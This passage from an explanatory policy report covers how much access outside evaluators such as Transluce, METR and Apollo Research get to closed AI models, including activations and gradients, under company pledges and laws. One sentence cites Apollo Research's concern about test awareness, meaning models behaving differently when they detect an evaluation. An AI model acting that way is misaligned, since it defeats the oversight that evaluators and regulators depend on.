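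Critics say this falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

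### Do the promises or the law include activations?

The September commitments compare evaluators' access to an employee's but don't list technical permissions. METR made the comparison more precise in its October 2026 proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, under which evaluators would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". For an evaluator studying a model's internals, that would include activations and probably gradients. But OpenAI has said that METR's first assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed.

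The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without giving anyone access to its models' activations.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets out how companies can meet some of their duties under the AI Act. According to Apollo Research, the code defines adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators to include chains of thought and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Apollo Research wants guidelines to clarify what counts as state-of-the-art access and suggests using them to extend white-box access to outsiders. It also argues that test awareness could defeat the aims of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but it cites no provision in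 either law that gives outside evaluators a right to activations.

For now, an independent evaluator who wants to repeat a white-box analysis on a closed model has to negotiate for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that would involve broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.
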